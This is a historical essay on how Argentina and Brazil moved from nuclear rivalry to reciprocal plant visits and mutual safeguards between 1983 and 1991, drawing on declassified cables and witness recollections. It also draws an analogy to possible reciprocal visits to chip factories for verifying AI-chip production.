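# From Presidential Visits to Mutual Nuclear Safeguards: Argentina and Brazil, 1985–1991, and the Case for Reciprocal Chip-Factory Visits

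## Two nuclear rivals without inspections, and why chip factories invite the comparison

Argentina and Brazil run the two most advanced nuclear programmes in Latin America. In 1983 both were learning to enrich uranium in plants that no outside inspector had a right to enter. Both had refused to join the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promise never to build nuclear weapons. By the end of 1991 they had signed a treaty that opened all the nuclear material in both countries to inspectors from a joint agency. Before that, they had issued a presidential declaration, set up a working group, visited each other's secret plants and agreed on a common set of accounting rules.

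Argentina and Brazil were rivals more than enemies, and their last war ended in 1828. Still, Brazilian officers in the 1970s trained for a war with Argentina, and until about 1960 Argentina avoided building roads in the provinces nearest Brazil, as a defence against occupation. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) records these memories from a 2012 conference in Rio de Janeiro, where the editors questioned retired diplomats and nuclear officials with declassified cables to hand. The editors warn that the witnesses tended to remember events as smoother than the cables show, so the many reassurances in the transcript deserve less weight.

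### Enrichment, reprocessing and safeguards

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Many power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent. Research reactors have used 20 to 90 per cent, and bomb designers want about 90 per cent.

The same type of plant can make both reactor fuel and bomb material. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Enriching it to 4 per cent for reactor fuel leaves about 24, and enriching it to 90 per cent for a bomb leaves hardly any. An operator who has made reactor fuel has therefore done more than half of the work of making bomb material, and can do the rest by running the product through the plant again. A neighbour looking at the building from outside cannot tell how far the plant enriches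 uranium, how much it produces, or whether a second plant exists elsewhere.

Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can then be used in a reactor or a weapon. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a Canadian-designed reactor, and afterwards suppliers scrutinized customers like Argentina and Brazil much more closely.

Safeguards are the accounting, inspections and surveillance used to check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, applies them worldwide. A supplier can demand them for a single plant it sells. "Full-scope" safeguards, which the NPT requires of countries without nuclear weapons, cover all the nuclear material in a country, including any the country produces itself.

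A peaceful nuclear explosion is a blast meant for civil engineering, such as digging a canal, but the device that produces it is a bomb. Roberto Ornstein, who ran international affairs at Argentina's atomic energy commission, recalled that the IAEA kept a division for such explosions until the end of the 1980s. But Oscar Camilión, Argentina's ambassador to Brazil from 1976, told the Rio conference that no sensible person really believed in them. He also remembered a technician telling him that you do not know everything until you have set one off.

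### Pilcaniyeu and the parallel programme

Argentina's power reactors ran on natural uranium, but it needed enriched uranium for a research reactor at home and another it was building in Peru. President Jimmy Carter's administration cut off the supply, and in March 1978 a new US law made full-scope safeguards a condition of nuclear exports. *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina’s and Brazil’s Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980* (2022) dates the start of Argentina's secret enrichment project to 14 June 1978. Ornstein called the decision a consequence of Carter's policy.

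The engineers chose a remote site at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia and a method called gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive gas, through membranes. Molecules that carry uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through slightly more often, but one membrane raises their share by a factor of only about 1.004 at best, so a useful plant needs hundreds of steps and a lot of electricity. In February 1981 a cascade of twenty steps enriched one gram. This showed that the membranes worked but little more, because twenty steps can raise the uranium-235 share of natural uranium only from 0.7 per cent to roughly 0.8.

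The plant was so secret that even Ornstein, a childhood friend of the commission's head, Carlos Castro Madero, did not learn of it until late on. When US satellite photographs raised suspicions, the American embassy sent its nuclear attaché to look. The Argentines "organized a false visit in which everything was camouflaged", as Ornstein put it, and the attaché left without having talked to anyone. A visit is by invitation and shows only what the host chooses, whereas an inspection carries the right to check declared facts by agreed methods.

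Argentina announced its success on 18 November 1983, a few weeks before the military handed power to the elected president, Raúl Alfonsín. Argentina's president had first told Brazil's president by letter. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, then a young diplomat on the staff of Brazil's National Security Council, remembered surprise in Brasília but little alarm. A colleague at the Buenos Aires embassy had studied the power supply around Pilcaniyeu and concluded that there was too little electricity to run the compressors on a significant scale. This was a decent check to make without visiting the site, though it would have missed a plant with modest power needs.

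Brazil was building exactly that. It had first tried to buy the technology through a 1975 deal with West Germany for eight power reactors and plants for enrichment and reprocessing. The deal disappointed almost everyone. The Germans backed away from the sensitive parts, and the safeguards covered technical information as well as hardware. Critics in Brazil's nuclear commission argued that the country would never master the whole fuel cycle that way. In 1979 the new military president, João Figueiredo, approved a secret second effort outside safeguards, which Brazilians came to call the "parallel" programme. The army, navy and air force each had their own laboratories, staff and budget. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, attributes this division to competition between the services for scarce money rather than to a deliberate plan. The navy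 won that competition. It wanted reactors for submarines and argued against a bomb, although some other officers argued for one.

The navy used gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride so fast that the heavier molecules drift to the wall. Centrifuges use far less electricity than diffusion, but their rotors have to withstand the speed. Rotors made of carbon steel and stainless steel failed, and the engineers had to learn to make a much stronger alloy, working from a small imported sample. After one machine exploded, the staff ran their tests behind sandbags and stood outside. Castro Neves recalled that eight centrifuges were running when Argentina made its announcement.

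*Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina’s and Brazil’s Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980* states that Brazil achieved enrichment "on an industrial scale" in March 1982. That is hard to believe, because the same article describes the navy testing a cascade of just nine machines in 1985. Material for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and an early centrifuge delivers a few units a year at most. Nine of them would have needed more than a century. A neighbour had reason to fear the next stage, because engineers who can build nine centrifuges can in time build a thousand, in a hall that draws little power and looks like any other workshop.

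Argentina also had a reprocessing project, a pilot plant at Ezeiza near Buenos Aires. Luiz Felipe Lampreia, then an adviser to Brazil's foreign minister, remembered its announcement in 1978 as perhaps the most anxious moment in the relationship. Castro Neves agreed there was anxiety but said it passed quickly, partly because Brazilian technicians went to Ezeiza and saw how small the plant was. Ornstein added that Argentina had little fuel to reprocess there, because the used fuel from its power reactors was under IAEA safeguards and reprocessing it required German or Canadian consent.

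### Why both governments refused full safeguards

Carasales (1995), an Argentine ambassador who had represented his country in disarmament talks, explains the official reasoning in *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement*. Both governments thought the NPT was unfair because it let a few states keep nuclear weapons and imposed on everyone else a control system that those states had designed and were exempt from. Full-scope safeguards came with the treaty, so both governments refused those too.

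Both countries accepted IAEA safeguards on plants built with foreign help, so Argentina's German-built power reactor, Atucha I, had inspectors, but Pilcaniyeu did not. Both also avoided being fully bound by the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean. Argentina signed without ratifying, and Brazil ratified on conditions that kept the treaty from applying to it. Both read the treaty as permitting peaceful nuclear explosions and considered its inspection procedures a threat to commercial and technical secrets.

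Argentina's refusal cut it off from American supplies, so it turned to the Soviet Union for enriched uranium and to China for heavy water, which its power reactors needed to run on natural uranium.

Whether anyone wanted a bomb is less clear than the official accounts suggest. Carasales states that neither country ever started a weapons programme, and a CIA report of October 1983 found no evidence of one in Brazil. Yet Castro Madero told a press conference in 1979 that Argentina could build a nuclear weapon if it wanted to, and in 1990 Brazil's science minister revealed that the armed forces had given the president a 50-page classified document with plans for a weapons programme. Carasales is probably right about what the two countries built, but in 1983 neither country had a way to confirm it about the other.

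### The dam, the 1980 agreement and Findley's plan

For most of the 1970s, the worst quarrel between Argentina and Brazil was about water. Brazil and Paraguay were building the Itaipu dam on the Paraná River, a few miles upstream from Argentina, which planned a dam downstream at Corpus. The water level at one site limited the height of the dam at the other. Argentina insisted that Brazil consult it before building, while Brazil was counting on Itaipu for about 30 per cent of its energy. Some Argentines talked of a "water bomb", meaning that Brazil could deliberately open the floodgates and flood the plains below.

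Brazil's president Ernesto Geisel decided in 1974 that nuclear talks could advance only after the river dispute was over, although engineers from the two programmes were already exchanging visits. The final haggling over water levels was about 50 centimetres, which, according to Castro Neves, turned out to be the margin of error. In October 1979 the three countries signed an agreement that fixed compatible levels. Argentina accepted the Itaipu plans, and Brazil accepted Argentina as a party to the treaty on the river's use.

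Seven months later, on 17 May 1980, the two military governments signed their first nuclear cooperation agreement in Buenos Aires, during the first visit by a Brazilian president since 1935. It covered exchanges of experts, joint research and some industrial trade. Argentina lent Brazil natural uranium, which Brazil returned with a little extra as interest. A Brazilian factory made the base of the pressure vessel for Argentina's next reactor, Atucha II. A plan for Argentina to supply fuel tubes failed because nobody had consulted the Brazilian company that ran the power plant.

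Castro Madero pushed for the agreement mainly as a defence against Washington. He reasoned that if Argentina and Brazil visibly worked together, foreign governments would find it harder to accuse them of an arms race. But the agreement contained no promise to forgo weapons and no right to inspections, and both governments were secretly working on enrichment when they signed it.

Mutual inspections had been proposed three years earlier, in August 1977, when Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, travelled to Buenos Aires and Brasília. He suggested that the two countries inspect each other's nuclear plants and jointly renounce nuclear explosives, outside the NPT. The *Washington Post* published the plan in September, and Findley presented it in person to Argentina's president, Jorge Videla, and to Brazil's vice-president. Brazil's foreign ministry dismissed it immediately. Argentina's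 foreign minister liked it, and Mallea and colleagues found that Argentine officials repeatedly tried to interest Brazil in some version of it over the following years. American diplomats also came to support the idea once they saw that pressure was not working.

Alfonsín's government again proposed mutual inspections to Brazil in 1985 but got a declaration and a working group instead. The dates below come from Carasales, a chronology by Mallea and colleagues, and a list in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

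| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| November 1985 | Presidents Alfonsín and José Sarney declare both programmes peaceful and set up a joint working group |
| July 1986 | The two countries agree to notify each other of nuclear accidents |
| December 1986 | A second declaration and a protocol name areas for technical cooperation |
| July 1987 | Sarney visits Pilcaniyeu |
| September 1987 | Brazil tells Argentina, then the public, that it can enrich uranium |
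| April 1988 | Alfonsín visits Aramar, the navy's enrichment site at Iperó; the working group becomes a permanent committee |
| November 1988 | Sarney visits the reprocessing plant at Ezeiza |
| July 1990 | New presidents Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor endorse the earlier accords |
| 28 November 1990 | Menem and Collor announce a common accounting system and mutual inspections |
| 18 July 1991 | The Guadalajara Agreement makes peaceful use binding and creates the joint agency, ABACC |
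| 13 December 1991 | Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA sign the Quadripartite Agreement on full-scope safeguards |
| 26 August 1992 | The parties to the Treaty of Tlatelolco approve changes to its control procedures |
| 18 January 1994 | Argentina ratifies the amended Treaty of Tlatelolco |
| 30 May 1994 | Brazil ratifies the amendments and brings the treaty into force for itself |

### Chip factories

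A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers. Its scarcest tool is the lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on the wafer with light. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The previous generation uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, at 193 nanometres, and can print almost as finely only if the fab exposes a layer several times, which costs more and spoils more chips. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 through export controls, which are rules that ban or license sales abroad. In *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute call for the controls to cover many DUV machines too. They estimate that Chinese firms bought about 90 of the more capable DUV type in 2024, and they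 expect China's fleet to be able to print the 1.6 million AI chip dies that Huawei is aiming for in 2026. Their calculation is rough and they are arguing for tighter rules, but it shows that a machine's label is a poor guide to its use.

Chip factories resemble enrichment plants in that a DUV machine sold for ordinary chips can also make chips for AI, and an outsider cannot see which ones leave the building. The most capable AI systems need very large numbers of these chips. Governments that wanted to agree on limits to AI would want to know how many the other side was making, and they would have to start counting at a fairly small number of fabs. So people who study such agreements ask whether rivals could open fabs to each other, perhaps by invitation at first, as Argentina and Brazil did with their enrichment plants. However, the United States denied technology to both Argentina and Brazil,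 putting them "side by side on the defendants' bench" in Castro Neves's words, whereas it is now leading the effort to deny chipmaking tools to China, its own rival.

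## The 1985 declaration and the working group that replaced an inspection plan

Brazil's last military government was the first to suggest a joint declaration. On 3 December 1983, a week before Alfonsín took office, Brazil's foreign minister, Ramiro Saraiva Guerreiro, met his future Argentine counterpart, Dante Caputo, in Buenos Aires. Argentina had announced its enrichment success two weeks earlier. Guerreiro suggested that the two governments could jointly declare that they did not intend to produce nuclear explosives, while keeping their right to every other use of nuclear energy. Caputo liked the idea.

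That same month the presidents of the two national physics societies, Fernando de Souza Barros of Brazil and Luis Másperi of Argentina, signed a declaration that went further, asking their governments for an agreement on cooperation and mutual control of nuclear activities. In July 1984 the Mexican society joined them in calling for inspections throughout Latin America and the Caribbean, and the Argentine and Brazilian societies then issued a joint appeal every year. Freire Junior, Hurtado and colleagues (2015) argue in *Nuclear Weapons in Regional Contexts* that these appeals reinforced official policy. That may be true, but Souza Barros co-wrote the article, so it is not an independent assessment.

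### The renunciation that failed in 1984

Two diplomats, Roberto Abdenur of Brazil and Jorge Sábato of Argentina, took up Guerreiro's idea in 1984, alongside meetings about trade and foreign debt. Abdenur (1985) recounts the talks in *Brazil-Argentina. Nuclear energy*, a secret memo to Guerreiro. He told Sábato that, in his personal opinion, if either country built a nuclear device, even for civil engineering, a race would follow. Sábato agreed, and said that Argentina would enrich uranium only to 20 per cent.

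According to the Wilson Center's *The Brazilian Proposal to Renounce Peaceful Nuclear Explosions and the Argentine Response*, a dossier of declassified papers, a State Department official approached the Argentine embassy in January 1984 and said that nuclear relations would improve if Argentina and Brazil renounced nuclear explosives or adopted mutual inspections, even outside the NPT.

Alfonsín approved the joint statement. Brazil's president, Figueiredo, had no objection in principle but wanted the agencies in the nuclear programme to examine it, and the agencies could not agree. Some officials doubted the timing and feared that outsiders would read the statement as a retreat from Brazil's basic positions. Abdenur assured Sábato that Brazil was not considering explosives, and that their talks had been "only a hypothetical exercise between the two of us". A planned meeting between Figueiredo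 and Alfonsín never took place, and the military government left office in March 1985.

The statement would not have opened any plants to inspection or limited enrichment, but agencies that first saw it after diplomats had drafted it still would not accept it.

### What Argentina proposed in 1985

In February 1985 Alfonsín went further, telling Brazil's president-elect, Tancredo Neves, that Argentine technicians were studying a safeguards system for Latin America. In March he told the press. Diplomats from eight countries asked Brazil's foreign ministry whether negotiations had started. In an internal note, *Nuclear Energy. Brazil-Argentina Relations* (1985), ministry officials worried that Brazil would have to turn down a "maximalist" plan in public. They pointed out that Brazil's nuclear agencies had not agreed even on the much milder joint statement. Neves died before taking office, and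 his vice-president, José Sarney, became president.

The Argentine plan was more modest than those officials feared. A memo of 13 May, the Argentine General Directorate for Nuclear Affairs and Disarmament's *Cooperation with Brazil in the Field of Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (1985), traces it to a political decision of 1984 and lists what "mutual guarantees" would consist of:

- a joint declaration that both programmes were exclusively peaceful
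- regular meetings to exchange information about important plants and their purpose
- notice of new plants and of significant changes to old ones
- possible visits, on conditions that the two sides would negotiate case by case.

The directorate objected that IAEA-style safeguards would reveal valuable designs and waste money on routine inspections of equipment that was useless for making weapons. Under the Argentine plan, the host could negotiate the terms of every visit, so it would not have been accepting inspections, although later accounts often call the plan a system of mutual inspections.

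The directorate's head, Adolfo Saracho (1985), in *Cooperation with Brazil on Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy*, wrote a second memo the next day with three aims for an agreement. It should assure each country that the other was not developing nuclear explosives. It should protect industrial secrets as far as possible and not hold back peaceful technology. And it should bring the two nuclear industries closer together, so that they could win customers in Latin America. (The Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust* links these aims to the memo of 13 May, which does not contain them.)

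The first two aims conflict, because the more a host conceals to protect its designs, the less a visitor can learn about what the plant is for. Saracho did not resolve this. He proposed an interim package under the existing cooperation agreement, with a declaration, regular meetings and notice of new plants, but no visits. Argentina's opening step was therefore already close to what the presidents signed six months later. Caputo took the proposal to Brazil's new foreign minister, Olavo Setúbal, in May. Setúbal was receptive and promised to consult the rest of his government.

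### Two alarms

In early September the newspaper *Correio Braziliense* reported that Brazil's army minister, General Leônidas Pires Gonçalves, favoured building an atomic bomb. The press attributed similar remarks to the president of the Senate and several members of Congress. Argentina's ambassador, Rafael Vazquez, asked for an urgent meeting with Setúbal, who was away in São Paulo. Setúbal's chief of staff told Vazquez that the general had denied the story, but Vazquez wanted to hear it from Setúbal. In *Cable from Rafael Vazquez, Argentinian Ambassador to Brazil, Requesting Meeting*, Vazquez (1985) also asked Buenos Aires whether it could use the scare to speed up an understanding between the two governments. Several parts of the Brazilian government then came out against a bomb.

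The second alarm came on 10 October. A Brazilian air force Bandeirante, a twin-engined transport plane, took off from Bariloche at 9:33 a.m. with a flight plan west to Puerto Montt in Chile. The pilot turned round and flew over the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu at 9:47 and again at 9:50. The head of the plant reported it that afternoon. Saracho (1985), in *Overflight by Brazilian Military Plane at Pilcaniyeu Uranium Enrichment Plant*, noted that the route to Chile did not require this turn and suggested a protest note, which the government could keep confidential so the press would not learn of it.

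In two passes, the crew could have seen the size of the buildings and perhaps the power lines, but not how far the plant was enriching uranium. If the air force did this on purpose, somebody in Brazil thought even that limited information was worth a diplomatic incident. This is hard to reconcile with the Wilson Center's conclusion that the talks of 1983 to 1985 had kept both sides "comfortably aware" of each other's intentions and capabilities.

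### Why Brazil declined

By the end of October, Setúbal had settled on a smaller step. In *Brazil-Argentina. Cooperation on Nuclear Energy* (1985), he recommended to Sarney a joint statement of peaceful purpose and a working group. His main worry was foreign suppliers. Brazil's nuclear commission was struggling to get American permission for a measuring device it had already bought, and Brazil would not accept the conditions France had put on a sale of compressors. Setúbal thought good nuclear relations with Argentina would make it easier for both countries to keep refusing controls, as long as the statement did not look like a concession to foreign pressure.

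Ten days later his officials at the foreign ministry set out tactics for the preparatory talks in a briefing paper, *Information for the Meeting on Nuclear Issues with Argentine Authorities* (1985). They advised the negotiators to offer the working group only as a counter-proposal if the Argentines brought up reciprocal visits. Argentina had two power reactors running and had probably mastered enrichment, which gave it a stronger bargaining position. But its nuclear programme owed about $1.8 billion to West German banks, so the officials expected Argentina to want concrete results. Brazil could reply that announcing talks about visits would only attract more foreign pressure. The officials cited an American mission that had gone to India and Pakistan in September to push them into nuclear negotiations.

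The preparatory meeting on 12 November went much as they had predicted. The Argentines brought a draft declaration whose fourth point committed both presidents to a "system of mutual guarantees". *Brazil-Argentina. Cooperation on Nuclear Affairs* (1985), a memo to Sarney, summarizes their argument that the system would prove neither country was making nuclear explosives, without tying them to the NPT, and would still allow nuclear propulsion, which Brazil's navy wanted. The Brazilians called these arguments valid but thought it more prudent not to rush, and offered the working group instead. Among themselves, the foreign ministry, the National Security Council and the nuclear commission thought a guarantee system might be premature and wanted to study first how it would affect Brazil's "relative parity" with Argentina.

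Parity probably mattered more than the argument about foreign pressure. Argentina had already announced Pilcaniyeu, while Brazil had announced nothing about the navy's centrifuges. None of these Brazilian papers mentions the centrifuges, but a system of visits in 1985 would have forced Brazil either to show how far behind it was or to hide the site and risk discovery. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a history based on archives in Argentina, Brazil and Germany, adds that Sarney had limited room for manoeuvre with the armed forces, which delayed a formal system until his successor took over.

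### What the presidents signed

Alfonsín and Sarney signed the Joint Declaration on Nuclear Policy at Foz do Iguaçu, on the Brazilian side of the border, on 30 November 1985. In *Letter dated 22 January 1986 from the Permanent Representatives*, Muñiz and Maciel (1986) sent the text to the United Nations for circulation to all members. The declaration's first three points follow the Argentine draft closely. The presidents commit themselves to developing nuclear energy solely for peaceful purposes, say they intend to cooperate closely, and hope other Latin American countries will join them. The signed text replaces the draft's "declare" with "reiterate", which made it clear that the presidents were conceding nothing new.

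The working group replaced the fourth point. The foreign ministries would run it, with members from both countries' nuclear commissions and nuclear companies. Its job was to promote nuclear relations and technology and to set up "mechanisms to safeguard the prevailing interests of peace, security and development in the region". Argentines could read that phrase as leaving room for mutual guarantees without Brazilians having to read it as a promise of them. The only deadline was for the first meeting, which the ministries had to call within 120 days.

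| | Abdenur and Sábato's idea, 1984 | Argentine plan, May 1985 | Signed declaration, November 1985 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renunciation of nuclear explosives | Yes | An aim of the agreement | No |
| Regular meetings | No | Yes | A working group |
| Notice of new plants | No | Yes | No |
| Visits | No | Case by case | No |
| Right of inspection | No | No | No |

The missing renunciation left a gap, because a promise of "peaceful purposes" did not rule out a nuclear test described as civil engineering. Setúbal had also wanted the presidents to condemn the spread of nuclear weapons, but the signed text does not do that either. It does include a passage, absent from the Argentine draft, about his main complaint, the growing problems in the international supply of nuclear equipment.

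The Wilson Center's archive holds the unsigned Argentine draft of the declaration, with blanks for the place and dates, under the title *Brazil-Argentina Foz do Iguaçu Joint Declaration on Regional Nuclear Policy* (1985). A reader who takes it for the signed text will wrongly conclude that the presidents agreed to mutual guarantees.

### The working group and its limits

The first nuclear agreements after the declaration covered uncontroversial subjects. Protocol 11, signed in July 1986, three months after Chernobyl, committed each country to inform the other immediately of a nuclear accident and to help in an emergency. The two governments signed it before the IAEA's conventions on the same subjects opened for signature. It required them to share nuclear information only after an accident. Protocol 17, in December, listed areas for joint work, including detectors, electronics, instruments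 and high-density fuel, which allows a research reactor to run on less enriched uranium. Carasales names no enrichment or reprocessing project among them. Both protocols were part of an economic integration programme with protocols on nearly 30 issues.

In April 1988 the presidents turned the working group into a permanent committee. According to the Wilson Center, it was to meet every 120 days, alternating between the two countries, and discuss all nuclear matters.

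A standing group gives officials a routine occasion to ask awkward questions. In September 1985 Vazquez had to request an urgent interview with a minister to find out whether Brazil's army wanted a bomb, and the request itself signalled alarm. With regular meetings, an Argentine official could put the question on the agenda. The group also included the nuclear commissions from the start, whereas in 1984 two diplomats had worked alone and the agencies had stopped them afterwards. Unlike the 1984 talks, it did not depend on one pair of presidents. Setúbal had expected some of this, telling Sarney that a group would make the declaration more consistent and durable, and that press coverage of its meetings would make rumours of rivalry harder to sustain.

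Carasales gives much of the credit to the foreign ministries, which he considers the most convinced of the need to move fast. He was a career diplomat, so he is partly praising his own side. His account also fits Argentina better than Brazil, where the foreign ministry had devised the working group in part to avoid discussing visits.

Industrial cooperation, the third of Saracho's aims, achieved little. The foreign ministers added an annex on it to Protocol 17 three years later, and businessmen from both countries formed a committee. But both nuclear programmes were stagnating, and private companies were reluctant to start new ventures.

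Progress towards inspections was no faster. In 1986 Argentina proposed a regional verification body called SUDATOM, a name that West German diplomats had suggested in 1974 on the model of Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Argentina wanted to prevent proliferation after a former Brazilian military minister had said that Brazil would have its first bomb in 1990. It also hoped that mutual inspections would allow both countries to drop their reservations about the Treaty of Tlatelolco. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* found that the proposal left open whether inspections would be regular or occasional, and the two governments did not adopt it. When a Brazilian newspaper reported shafts for a nuclear test at Cachimbo in August 1986, the declaration gave the working group no right to inspect the site.

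Carasales observes that the words "inspection", "control" and "safeguarding" did not appear in any document the two countries signed until 1989. The UN's English translation of the 1985 declaration does contain the verb "safeguard", but the group was meant to safeguard the interests of peace, not nuclear material. The negotiators repeatedly used the words "confidence" and "trustworthiness".

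## The visits to Pilcaniyeu, Aramar and Ezeiza, and what they could prove

Brazil's negotiators turned down a system of nuclear visits in November 1985. Later that month, during the summit at Foz do Iguaçu, Alfonsín toured the Itaipu dam, which Argentina had spent more than a decade opposing. Both sides later claimed the idea. In the Rio transcript edited by Mallea and colleagues, Saracho says that Alfonsín proposed the tour. Rubens Ricupero, who was Sarney's special adviser, remembered Sarney boasting that he had invited Alfonsín against other people's opinion. Argentina learned nothing new about the dam, but the tour showed the public in both countries that the quarrel was over. Alfonsín later tried the same kind of gesture with a nuclear plant.

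### Technicians at São Paulo

Nuclear officials were already visiting each other. In August 1983 Rex Nazaré Alves, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, toured Argentine facilities with an official of the state company Nuclebrás. Pilcaniyeu was still secret, so they presumably did not visit it.

In December 1986 Alfonsín and Sarney signed their second nuclear declaration in Brasília. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it called cooperation an important way to build mutual confidence. That month Brazil also invited Argentine specialists to IPEN, the nuclear research institute in São Paulo where the navy was developing its centrifuges. The chronology by Mallea and colleagues calls the guests "inspectors", but they came by invitation and had no right to check anything. The editors could not find out whether technicians or diplomats had the idea for the visit. When they asked,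 Saracho said only that technical exchanges were much older than the presidential ones.

Castro Neves recalled that IPEN's first enrichment facility was about the size of the conference room in Rio. None of the witnesses said whether the Argentines saw it. Brazil did not officially tell Argentina that it could enrich uranium until nine months later, so the hosts may well have kept the visitors out.

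Ornstein said that technicians generally had unlimited access on such visits, but that the hosts did not necessarily disclose details of manufacturing, because both countries had developed the technology themselves and it had commercial value. The hosts wanted guests to understand a plant's "dimension and capacity" but did not want to hand over the whole design.

### Sarney at Pilcaniyeu, July 1987

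Inviting Sarney to Pilcaniyeu was Alfonsín's idea, according to Saracho, who helped organize the visit. The foreign ministry supported it at once, and Argentina's atomic energy commission did not object. Sarney flew to Bariloche in the middle of the Patagonian winter with around a hundred people. The presidents were freezing as they walked through the plant, while technicians answered the visitors' questions. Ornstein thought the presidents and some of the people with them did not understand many of the explanations.

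The invitation caused some worry in Brasília. Castro Neves remembered the first reaction as "we will have to open Aramar", the navy's new enrichment site at Iperó, which had no safeguards either. He and his colleagues were pleased that Argentina was willing to show one of the most sensitive parts of its programme, but they were nervous about the comparison, and he joked that if the two sides were going to see each other naked, he hoped to look the prettier.

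Nazaré was the main objector. According to the editors, Mallea and colleagues, he advised Sarney against opening a Brazilian plant in return because he feared that each visit would create pressure for more transparency. Castro Neves, one of the witnesses, said that the objection had little to do with Argentina, and that Nazaré had spent years making himself the leader of the nuclear sector and distrusted anything that might change the balance inside it. Both explanations may be true. If Nazaré did fear growing pressure for transparency, he was right, since mutual inspections followed within a few years.

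On 17 July 1987 the presidents signed a declaration at Viedma, and the following month they sent it to the United Nations, which circulated it as *Letter dated 7 August 1987 from the Chargés d'affaires a.i* (United Nations, 1987). Spektor reads the declaration as a joint commitment to end the secrecy around both programmes. That went further than the 1985 declaration, in which the presidents had committed to peaceful purposes but not to showing anything.

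### A gift or a lever?

Saracho insisted that the invitation was a unilateral gesture. Argentina and the other members of the Group of Six (Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania) were calling on the United States and the Soviet Union to disarm, and he said a government that lectured the superpowers had to be consistent and open its own plants. Nicholas Wheeler, one of the editors, suggested another motive. Alfonsín might have opened Pilcaniyeu to make Brazil feel obliged to open Aramar, perhaps because the Cachimbo shafts had left some anxiety in Buenos Aires. Saracho conceded that officials had speculated about a return visit and considered security, but said these were "not in the forefront".

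The Wilson Center's dossier is closer to Wheeler's account. It describes the invitation as a response to the report about Cachimbo and says Argentina knew that Pilcaniyeu worried Brazil. A La Nación opinion article, *Un acercamiento histórico*, treats the invitation as the culmination of a deliberate confidence-building policy.

These accounts are closer than the argument in Rio made them sound. Alfonsín could sincerely have wanted to set an example and also have expected Brazil to follow it. Castro Neves and his colleagues assumed from the first day that they would have to reciprocate, so the invitation put pressure on Brazil even if nobody in Buenos Aires had intended it to.

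### Ricupero's letter, September 1987

When Sarney visited Pilcaniyeu, Brazil had still not told Argentina about its own success in enriching uranium. Sarney knew the navy's centrifuges were running, because officials had briefed him soon after he became president. Seven weeks after the visit, he sent Ricupero to Buenos Aires with a letter.

Argentina had set the precedent in November 1983 with the letter from Bignone, its last military president, to Figueiredo. That letter soon reached the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo*. Sarney took more care, telephoning Alfonsín the day before the visit and sending the message with a member of his own staff rather than a foreign ministry diplomat.

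*Cable on Ambassador Rubens Ricupero's Meetings with President Alfonsín* (1987), a secret Brazilian embassy telegram published by the Wilson Center, describes the visit. Ricupero landed on the afternoon of 3 September in an air force plane and drove straight to the presidential residence at Olivos. Alfonsín began to read the message, then stopped to say how glad he was. He said the achievement made him "proud as a Latin American". He asked whether Argentina could publicize the message after the announcement in Brasília, and Sarney agreed by telephone. Jorge Sábato, who had taken part in the 1984 talks, came to the embassy shortly afterwards and said that advance notice would let his government prepare for questions at home.

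Sarney announced the news on 4 September, the day after Ricupero's visit. Carasales writes that each government informed the other "well before" going public, but in this case Argentina had less than a day's notice. That was enough as a courtesy and to prepare a press statement, but not for anyone to check the claim. In his reply, Alfonsín still said he was convinced that Brazil's programme was exclusively peaceful. He added that the two countries together had now mastered the main enrichment techniques, gaseous diffusion and centrifuges.

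Ricupero believed that the announcement made the later agreements easier. As long as Brazilians thought they were behind, he said, it was very difficult to persuade the people who mattered to move forward. After the announcement "it was as if we had tied the game", and both sides could more easily freeze the situation. He admitted that the tie might have been more perception than fact, and he had followed nuclear policy only from the outside. Still, his explanation fits the worry about "relative parity" in Brazil's papers of 1985. A country that is behind also has reason to fear that any agreed limit will make its weakness permanent, and Brazil's success eased that fear.

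Brazil became more willing to open its programme once it had acquired the technology that worried outsiders. If Argentina had made visits a condition for any further cooperation in 1985, Brazil would probably have refused until its centrifuges worked.

### Alfonsín at Aramar, April 1988

Sarney's decision to open Aramar surprised some Argentines. Ornstein said his colleagues had seriously doubted whether the Brazilian navy would let them in. Neither the navy minister, Admiral Henrique Sabóia, nor the programme's manager, Othon Luiz Pereira da Silva, objected. Castro Neves remembered some jealousy among lower-ranking naval engineers, who did not like Argentines looking at their work, but their superiors decided quickly and nobody contested the decision.

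Secondary accounts disagree about the date of the Aramar visit. A chapter by Mallea and colleagues places Alfonsín at Resende, a different site, in 1986, although their own chronology puts the Aramar visit in April 1988. The Wilson Center gives April 1998, evidently a misprint. The declaration's text settles the date, since it shows that the presidents signed it at Iperó on 8 April 1988. Their successors also listed it under 1988 in the *Declaración sobre Política Nuclear Común Argentino-Brasileña* (United Nations, 1990).

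According to the Iperó declaration, in the United Nations' *Carta de fecha 10 de mayo de 1988 dirigida al Secretario General* (1988), Alfonsín and Sarney inaugurated the site together by starting up a unit of the enrichment plant, named after Admiral Álvaro Alberto. By taking part, Alfonsín publicly endorsed the plant, which would have made it awkward for Argentina to complain about it later.

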